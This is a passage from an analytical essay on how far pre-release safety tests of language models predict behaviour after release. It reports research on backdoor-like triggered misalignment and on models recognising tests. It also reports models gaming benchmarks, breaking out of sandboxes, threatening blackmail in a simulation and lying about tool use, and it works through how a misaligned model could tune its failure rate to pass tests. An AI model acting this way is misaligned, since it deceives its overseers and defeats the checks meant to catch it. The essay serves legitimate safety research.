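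A developer has some reason to dismiss the hypothesis that a model will turn dangerous on an arbitrary date, since nothing in its training would have picked out that date. The developer has much less reason to dismiss the hypothesis that the change will depend on something the model can easily detect, such as whether a request is in English, involves code, or looks like a test.

### Which facts could license the inference?

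Norton would look for facts about the subject instead of relying on a general preference for simple or accessible hypotheses. On his material theory of induction, "All emeralds are green" is a good generalisation because we know that an emerald's colour comes from traces of chromium or vanadium, which don't depend on when someone first looks at the stone. No known fact of this kind supports "All emeralds are grue".

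A few cases are enough to support a general claim if a strong enough fact links them to the rest, but even 3,000 may not be enough without one. In later work, Norton discusses Marie Curie's claim about the crystal form of radium chloride, which she based on tiny samples. Chemists could accept it because crystallographers already knew that a substance generally has one characteristic crystal form.

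The main objection to Norton's theory is that it leads to a regress. We learned the facts about minerals by induction, so further facts must justify those inductions, and we need still more facts to justify the inductions behind those. If the chain of facts goes on forever, runs in a circle or stops at something unsupported, Hume's problem seems to return. Norton replies that the chains lead into a large body of science whose parts support each other, and that nobody has shown this to be harmful. That is a weak answer to Hume, since someone who believed in grue emeralds could also build a body of mutually supporting beliefs. But we can still use the theory to compare inductions, because some rest on far more established knowledge than others.

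It would help to know that a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are the same in deployment as they were in the tests, which engineers can check. It would also help to know that its training data didn't associate bad behaviour with some particular kind of request. A developer can check this in part, although the data may be enormous. A third useful fact would be that whatever makes the model refuse harmful requests doesn't depend on anything that differs between tests and deployment, but checking this requires an understanding of the model's internal workings that researchers mostly lack.

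Until 2025, a developer might have added that training a model on a narrow task changes how it does that task and little else.

### Emergent misalignment

That year, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they used 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck.

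About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. The model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes an exchange in which a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts and the model answered that AIs should rule the world. Fine-tuning on secure code for the same requests did not have this effect, so the insecure code was responsible. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

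If a developer had tested the original GPT-4o thoroughly, fine-tuned it for a coding product, and then retested only its coding, they would have had no warning of this.

Later work has confirmed the effect but made the 20% figure look less reliable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples and tested them on 3,202 items, where earlier studies had used about 50 questions at most. Misalignment appeared widely, while models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts showed almost none. But the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, on the model that judges the answers, and on how bad an answer must be to count. Two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

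Attempts to repair such models can also mislead developers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples, and it stayed well behaved when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again. They worked mainly with one model, so the result may not hold for others, but a developer who sees a quick recovery should check what caused it.

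### Bad behaviour that needs a trigger

Some of these models fit the "saferous" pattern closely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. They then asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and found no misaligned answers. For 800 answers, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1 in 267 on the rate of misaligned answers. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

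They got a similar result by training models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. These models passed the standard questions but misbehaved when told to format the answer as Python code. The harmful answers were as wide-ranging as in the original experiment and weren't about code.

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three models only on bad medical advice, with no harmless examples. Each training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.0% to 1.0% of the time without that instruction, and 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with it.

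| Model | Fine-tuned on | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code only | Coding context | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% helpful answers | Answer as Python text | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful answers | Answer as Python text | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o | 20% poisonous fish recipes | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
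| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code that users requested for teaching | Note about a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Bad medical advice with tags | Answer between tags | 0.0% | 22.8% |

Saxena's result is the closest to Goodman's puzzle. Every training example asked for tags and contained bad advice, so the examples fitted "give bad advice" just as well as "give bad advice when asked for tags". The models mostly learned the second rule, which most people would call more complicated. This may be because the models were well behaved to begin with, so the second rule required less change. The rule that seems natural to the tester may therefore not be the one the model has learned. In other subjects, misaligned answers were less confined to prompts with the cue. After training on risky financial advice with tags, the same Qwen model gave misaligned answers 16.25% of the time without the cue and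 40% with it.

Nobody can investigate whether Goodman's emeralds are grue before *t*, but a developer facing a case like these experiments can search the training data for bad examples and test the model on requests that resemble them. The test requests don't have to contain the exact cue. Saxena trained one model to misbehave when told to begin its reply with "it looks like a duck", and it misbehaved at least as often when the phrase was "it quacks like a duck".

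The cue is harder to find if nobody knows about the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester would be unlikely to guess it, and some of their cues were very strange. They trained a model to adopt Hitler's persona in some answers, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Afterwards, several versions of the model also identified themselves as Hitler when told *never* to adopt any unexpected characters.

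A mix with only 5% insecure code still produced misaligned answers with the cue, and the Hitler examples made up only about 3% of their set. But the researchers added the bad examples deliberately, and the effect was sometimes weak. GPT-4o fine-tuned on the teaching examples showed almost no effect, unlike GPT-4.1, and fine-tuning on helpful answers greatly reduced misalignment even with the cue. The experiments show that a clean record on standard questions can't rule out a hidden trigger, though not that ordinary released models have one.

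### How the deployed system stops being the tested one

*Further training* changes the weights, so the developer can no longer rely on the strongest link between the tests and deployment, which is that the tested and deployed models have the same weights. Most models are trained further in separate steps. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts these models with ones that would keep learning from their users. Suppose a coding assistant learns from whether users are satisfied. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason for their request, so the assistant may gradually learn to give way whenever someone objects. The original tests of its refusals would then no longer describe its behavior, even though nobody had attacked it or decided to change it.

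*New tools* don't change the weights, but they change what the model reads and can do. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, exploited far more software flaws once Project Naptime gave it different supporting software. Tools can also expose bad behaviour that doesn't appear in conversation. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that became misaligned by learning to cheat on their training tasks. Further safety training removed the misalignment on tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model carried out tasks.

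*Memory* usually means that the system stores text from earlier sessions and shows it to the model later. Changes to memory are easier to reverse than further training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a developer can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Still, a test that starts with an empty memory doesn't show how the model will respond when its memory holds six months of one user's notes.

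*Changed instructions* are very common because companies that build products on a model write their own. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This reduced misalignment on the standard questions when there was no instruction. But the model gave misaligned answers when told to be truthful or direct, while the original GPT-4.1 did not.

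*Changed users* alter the mix of requests, and in this case we can calculate how much a clean test record still shows. Suppose that 30 of the company's 3,000 test conversations (1%) were about medicine, and that 20% of conversations are about medicine after release. If the model failed in 9.5% of medical conversations and never in any others, it would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures in testing. Its overall failure rate would be about 0.1% in the test mix but 1.9% after release.

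In general, when some kinds of conversation become more common, the ceiling rises by the largest factor of increase. Medical conversations became 20 times as common, so the ceiling is 20 times as high. If a kind of conversation never appeared in the tests, the factor is unlimited, and the ceiling is limited only by that kind's share of all conversations.

This assumes that the model treats each kind of conversation as it did before. If it does, a developer who expects the mix of conversations to change can test the rarer kinds more heavily and recalculate once they know the new mix. Burden recommends the more ambitious approach of measuring the abilities that explain a system's scores. For example, an 80% success rate on a set of mazes doesn't tell us how a system will do on harder ones. It is more useful to know the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which doesn't depend on the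 mix of mazes. But this approach requires knowing what makes a task difficult for the system, which is much clearer for mazes than for requests to behave well.

### Do safety findings expire?

More broadly, findings about AI models may go out of date quickly. Induction works well for things that change slowly. Astronomers could discover the laws of planetary motion because the planets' orbits were steady. AI developers, by contrast, are constantly trying to change the systems that safety researchers study. By the time researchers have examined enough models to generalise, newer models may have different training, tools and abilities. The pace of these changes may also become harder to predict as AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors.

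Unlike Hume's argument, this one relies on facts about a particular subject, so a practical reply is possible. A developer can attach a date and a version to each finding, state which tools and instructions it covers, and repeat the tests when any of these change. The claim would then be, for example, that version 3, without a browser, fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations of the kind users had in May. Releasing a later version would not make that claim false. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes similar proposals, such as stating how long a result is valid and which changes automatically require a new evaluation.

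Each new version of a model has to be tested again, and the evidence does not automatically accumulate. If the company releases a new version every month and each passes 3,000 tests, it will have 36,000 clean conversations after a year. If they all came from a single model, they would put a ceiling of 1 in 12,000 on its failure rate. For the latest version, the company can claim only 1 in 1,000, unless it has a reason to think that the earlier versions would have failed in the same places. Such a reason may exist, since emergent misalignment has persisted across several generations of models, and some findings about how training works may therefore last much longer than findings about any one version.

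The reply works less well for a model that never stops learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought in January 2026 that this was still some way off for the leading models. Such a model would change too quickly for a dated finding to be of much use. It could also learn from repeated tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. The Initiative suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. Their presence would be the kind of fact Norton's theory requires, but researchers don't yet have mature methods for following such mechanisms as a model learns.

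## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

A language model reads its tests, so a test can influence how it behaves. The inference from test results to behaviour after release therefore needs the fourth missing premise, that the model does not behave differently because someone is testing it. Inferences about the colour of swans don't need this premise, because observing a swan doesn't change its colour, although researchers still have to worry about which swans they see.

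Some systems have behaved differently when tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. People programmed the cars to do that, but such behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. In another of the paper's examples, researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replication, so they checked the replication rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. Selection for passing the test was enough to produce this behaviour, even though the organisms didn't understand the test. A language model could therefore behave differently when tested without being conscious or wanting to deceive anyone.

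### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a bad model fails in 1% of the conversations it does not recognise as tests and never fails in those it does. If it recognises 99% of tests, its chance of failing any one test is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Its chance of passing all 3,000 tests is then 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74. If it recognised no tests, that chance would be 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about 8 in 100 trillion.

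The table compares this model with a good one that never fails, for someone who thought the two equally likely before the tests.

| Share of tests the bad model recognises | Chance that 3,000 tests are all clean | Probability afterwards that the model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 in 10¹⁴ | 8 in 10¹⁴ |
| 50% | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 99% | 74% | 43% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

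A test that the model recognises gives no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. If the model recognises 99% of 3,000 tests, only 30 count, and the rule of three gives a ceiling of 10% on the failure rate in conversations that the model doesn't take for tests. The company would need 300,000 clean tests to get back to its ceiling of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

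The calculation assumes that whether a model recognises a test is unrelated to whether it would otherwise have failed it. That may be too optimistic, because scenarios that tempt a model to do something terrible are often contrived, which could make the most important tests easier to recognise than the rest.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement of models' ability to tell that they are being tested, which Joe Needham and colleagues made in 2025. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to identify the tests. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination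 gives 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Because a question that helps one model tell tests from real use may leave another near chance, they chose up to five questions separately for each model. One question was whether an end user would probably use the output or an evaluator would score it. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

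A model with an AUROC of 0.89 could still recognise 99% of tests, as in the example, if it also mistook many real conversations for tests. Suppose that its ratings of tests and of real conversations follow two bell curves of the same width. To flag 99% of tests, it would also have to flag about 72% of real conversations. If it behaved well whenever it suspected a test and failed 1% of the time otherwise, it would have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. After release, it would fail in 1% of the 28% of conversations it didn't flag, or about 28,000 times in 10 million conversations. The false alarms would prevent most of the harm, but the company's ceiling would still be badly wrong.

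Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't tell tests from real conversations when asked is unlikely to notice a test unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations they used also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

They found that whether a model takes a conversation for a test depends partly on which model wrote the replies in it. All the models they compared judged real conversations with Claude to be more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the difference remained after another model rewrote the last few messages. A replay of real conversations may therefore contain clues that no user put there. This matters for the company, whose conversations contain replies by its old model.

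### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would after release. The best evidence that some models behave differently when they think they are being tested comes from experiments that change what a model believes about its situation but keep the task the same.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model remarked on being tested, or refused to continue, in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Researchers at Anthropic, which made the model, found patterns in its internal activity that represented things like fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. But it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of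 being tested explained only part of its improvement over them.

A later study used a simulation in which the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. According to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*, the researchers then switched off internal patterns associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional". With those patterns off, Sonnet 4.5 threatened blackmail some of the time, so its clean record in the simulation was weaker evidence than it looked.

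Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the fivefold drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

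Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, which inflated its score. Recognition can also affect only some kinds of behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an April 2026 Anthropic system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests), suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made it cooperate more with people who wanted to misuse it, but had little effect on deception or the pursuit of power.

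### The position in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported more awareness of being tested in the models they released in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi infers that later Astra models will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course, but one increase between two models is weak evidence for that. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one Anthropic model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

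cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

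cheema's complaint is that the system card says almost nothing about which way these choices went or how large the effect was. This is a fair objection, because the 43% could consist mainly of harmless remarks about the test or mainly of cases in which the model would otherwise have done damage. Only the second possibility would seriously weaken a clean record.

The same problem affects one of the more encouraging results. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newest model may be better behaved or better at noticing that the scenarios are tests. Awareness probably isn't the whole explanation,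 because Opus 5.5 broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios even though its awareness score in the audits was almost the same as Mythos 5.1's.

### Testing as a game

In the worked example, the bad model's failure rate was fixed. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study a model that chooses its failure rate with the tests in mind. In their example, a company has a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times.

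If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it can tell that it is being tested, it will almost certainly fail at least one test. If an assistant passes every test, the odds that it is misaligned are then less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that the assistant cannot tell tests from real use but picks its failure rate *p* to do as much damage as possible. It has to pass the tests first, so it picks the *p* that maximises

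(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The best choice is a failure rate of 1 in 1,001. The misaligned assistant then has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it writes about 10 insecure programs in 10,000 uses. By Bayes' theorem, the company should still think a assistant with a clean record is 27% likely to be misaligned. The record and the starting odds are the same as before, but the failure rate now depends on the tests.

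In this case, more tests limit the damage but don't make the company much better at telling the two kinds of assistant apart. With 10,000 tests, the misaligned assistant's best failure rate falls to about 1 in 10,000. It still passes 37% of the time, but it then writes only one insecure program on average. But if the assistant values being used harmlessly even 1/1,001 as much as writing an insecure program, its best choice is never to write one.

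If the assistant can always tell tests from real use, it passes every test and does as it likes afterwards, so the tests provide no evidence about which kind of assistant it is. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that only sometimes sees a decisive clue. What it should infer from the absence of a clue depends on whether clues are more common in tests or in real use. If most tests contain one, its absence suggests real use. The assistant will then misbehave when it sees no clue, and the company can catch it in the few tests that lack one. If clues are common enough in real use, their absence suggests a test. The assistant can then behave well in every test and misbehave only when a clue shows that the use is real. If 5% of real uses contained such a clue, it could write 500 insecure programs in 10,000 uses, and the company could not reduce that number by running more tests.

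Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple games. A real developer doesn't know what goals a misaligned model would have or how well it would plan, and can't be sure of spotting every insecure program. But the game shows that adding tests doesn't always help, which you wouldn't expect if you treated tests as fair samples of the model's behavior.

### How much a small clue allows

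Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, looks for a limit on how differently a model could behave in tests and in deployment, whatever its aims. He calls the clues that distinguish the two "regime leakage" and measures them by their mutual information, *I*, which is zero if nothing the model sees tells it anything about which setting it is in. If *B* is the greatest harm that one action can do, his theorem is

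difference in average harm ≤ B × √(2I)

The proof has three steps. A model's actions depend on its input, so they can't carry more information about the setting than the input does. If they carry little information about it, the model must choose nearly the same mix of actions in both settings. The average harm is then nearly the same too. The last step requires each action to be equally harmful in both settings, but Santos-Grueiro's definitions allow the harm to depend on the setting.

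Suppose that tests and real conversations are equally common and that a model can correctly guess which one it is in 80% of the time. Under the theorem, its failure rates in the two settings could differ by up to 62 percentage points, and a direct calculation of the worst case gives 60. To guarantee a difference of no more than 1 in 1,000, the company would have to know that the model could guess correctly no more than 50.05% of the time. Every model that Li and colleagues examined guessed correctly far more often than that.

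The theorem therefore offers developers little reassurance, but it doesn't show that any model behaves differently in tests. It limits what a model could do with the clues, and most models may do nothing with them. It also means that harder and more varied tests can't by themselves separate a safe model from a "saferous" one, as long as every test contains a clue.

### Why some difference may always remain

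A model that could tell whether its actions had real consequences could distinguish tests from deployment, even if the developer had removed every clue it could find. Tests of an untrusted model have to be safe, because a test in which the model could do serious harm would be as risky as releasing it. A useful deployment has to let the model affect the world, which usually gives it some opportunity to do harm. The model wouldn't have to judge every case correctly. It would have a clean test record if it behaved well whenever it was unsure and misbehaved only when harm was clearly possible.

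The same difficulty affects attempts to measure, before release, whether a model can recognise tests. A developer might compare a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in an imitation of real use. But the imitation has to be safe, so it is also a test. A model that recognised both as tests would behave the same way in both, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it could not distinguish tests from real use.

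This argument is strongest for models that act over a long time, such as an agent that manages a company's servers. The simulated servers have to respond to everything the agent does, and any flaw in the simulation may reveal that it is a test. The argument is much weaker for the company's chatbot. If the harmful output is a single reply, such as instructions for making a poison, the company can test safely by not sending it to anyone. The model has already written the reply by then, so withholding it can't have revealed the test.

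### Noticing the difference and acting on it

A model may not notice the difference between a test and real use, even where one exists. Developers can also make the difference harder to notice. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes test scenarios that Anthropic builds from real internal transcripts and supports with realistic infrastructure. It is uncertain how long such efforts will keep working, because better models will both help developers build realistic tests and be better at spotting unrealistic ones. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

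Noticing a test makes the results misleading only if the model also has some reason, or at least some tendency, to behave differently. Many failures don't involve either. A model that gives bad medical advice because it doesn't know any better will give the same advice in a test it recognises. In its constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic also suspects that Sonnet 4.5 had no wish to fool anyone, and that recognising a test may simply have reminded it of its ethical principles. That would be reassuring about the model's aims, but the test results still wouldn't justify claims about its behaviour after release, because users would meet the model without that reminder.

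How much the company should worry therefore depends on how likely it thought this kind of model was before testing. Suppose it was 90% confident that its model was good. It split the other 10% between an ordinary bad model, which fails in 1% of all conversations, and the bad model that recognises 99% of tests, giving 9% to the first and 1% to the second. Then 3,000 clean tests would practically rule out the ordinary bad model and lower the probability that the model is bad from 10% to 0.8%. If the company had instead given 1% to the ordinary bad model and 9% to the one that recognises tests, the probability would have fallen only to 6.9%. Tests are still very useful for detecting ordinary faults, but the company can't use them to decide how to split the initial 10%.

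### Evidence from inside the model

Evidence other than behaviour may help the company with that. In experiments on Sonnet 4.5, for example, researchers watched the model recognise a test and then suppressed the recognition, which taught them something that no number of ordinary tests would have shown. Such an experiment can also support the developer's case. If suppressing awareness doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is some evidence for the fourth premise.

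What a model writes is a poorer guide to whether it suspects a test, because it may notice without saying so. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but didn't obviously behave as though they were unaware.

Internal evidence is also incomplete, because researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found. Suppressing a pattern may also change more than the model's beliefs about tests, so researchers need to check that interfering with unrelated patterns does not have the same effect.

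An experiment by Santos-Grueiro shows that information can still affect a model's answers after a separate program that reads the model's internal activity has stopped detecting it. He trained a small language model to agree that the Earth is flat when the prompt came from a flat-Earther but not when it came from a scientist. He then trained it to make the two kinds of prompt hard to tell apart from its internal activity. The program was soon little better than chance at identifying which kind of person was asking, but the model went on agreeing with the flat-Earther until Santos-Grueiro roughly doubled the training pressure.

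Kovařík and colleagues add that a capable model might behave differently under internal examination, though they think this would probably be harder than passing a standard benchmark. Anthropic doesn't rely on any single one of these methods. For the 5.2 models, it also used outside testers, monitoring during training, and reviews of transcripts from inside the company. Some of those transcripts record staff using the model for real work, so the model would have been right to conclude that it wasn't being tested in them.

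## How often have predictions from tests come true after release?

To apply Ramsey's criterion to safety tests, we need predictions that someone wrote down before seeing the outcome, and measurements of the same behaviour in real use. We can then count how often the predictions were right.

A test score differs from a prediction about behavior after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model gave unacceptable replies to about 18% of a set of difficult prompts about harassment. OpenAI had picked prompts that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that these error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It estimated that about 0.056% of replies in ordinary traffic might break its harassment rules, a rate more than 300 times lower. Data from later use could confirm or refute that estimate, but not the 18% figure.

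### Scoring the people who predict

Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposed testing how well developers can predict their own models. Chan (2024), in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, describes how a regulator might do this:

1. A developer submits a model together with its test results.
2. The regulator writes further tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs.
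3. The regulator describes these tests to the developer in detail but does not let the developer run them.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed at the task.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with what the model actually does.

If the developer gets only about half of the answers right, Chan thinks the regulator should be more cautious. It could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block the release.

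Requiring a developer to predict more than half of the results correctly is the right standard only if the model succeeds about half the time. If it fails 90% of the new tests, a developer who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time without being able to tell which tests it will pass. Chan suggests a better standard, comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. The regulator would also need many tests, since someone who guesses at random has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 out of 20 predictions right.

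Chan is unsure whether the scheme is worth the effort. A developer that doubts its results could just run more tests, and people may be so bad at these predictions that we would learn little from scoring individual developers. Penalties are also hard to design. Underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, but a regulator that punished only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate dangers.

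The larger limitation is that the second set of tests also takes place before release. A good score shows that a developer can use some test results to predict others. It would not reveal a failure that depends on a condition missing from both sets, so someone still has to compare the predictions with real use.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made that comparison for models in the company's GPT-5 series. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes their procedure in five steps:

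1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each known kind, another model grades the replies under fixed instructions. The proportion that it flags is the forecast.
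5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues did something similar to the company with 3,000 conversations, but on a much larger scale, analysing about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the results apply to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

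They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine included inventing facts, claiming to have finished work that the model had not done, and saying in its reasoning that it was being tested.

Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured outcome, the two can agree even when both are wrong. If the grader misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. Williams and colleagues checked their graders, but they acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning.

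The most important forecasts were for GPT-5.4. The team registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team did the analysis retrospectively, using data they already had.

### How good the forecasts were

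Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts" predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Challenging prompts are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 cases in which both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

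Part of that gap comes from how the predictions were scored. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe reply to the test prompts. The method therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. A test set that can't register a change has a real weakness, but these three misses are different from predicting a fall and getting a rise. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, so the simulation's 92% is based mostly on releases whose outcomes were already available.

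The simulation also forecast actual rates, and the forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

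These figures are less impressive when compared with the simple assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give this assumption a median error of about 1.5-fold and a correlation of 0.87, compared with about 1.5-fold and 0.88 for the simulation. In every model, inventing facts is far more common than promoting extremism, so any method that reflects this difference will produce a high correlation.

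Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this rival. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed number of failures. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use, per 100,000 replies | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
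|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best argument for the method. The rate of such lying more than tripled, and a developer who relied on the previous model's record would have had no warning. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer to it than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 cases. When the rate changed by less, the forecast was closer in only 3 of 9. This is roughly what we should expect, since the previous rate is a good prediction when little changes,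 but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

In "calculator hacking", a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated how often this happened by a factor of 21. The four other errors larger than twofold were also underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model.

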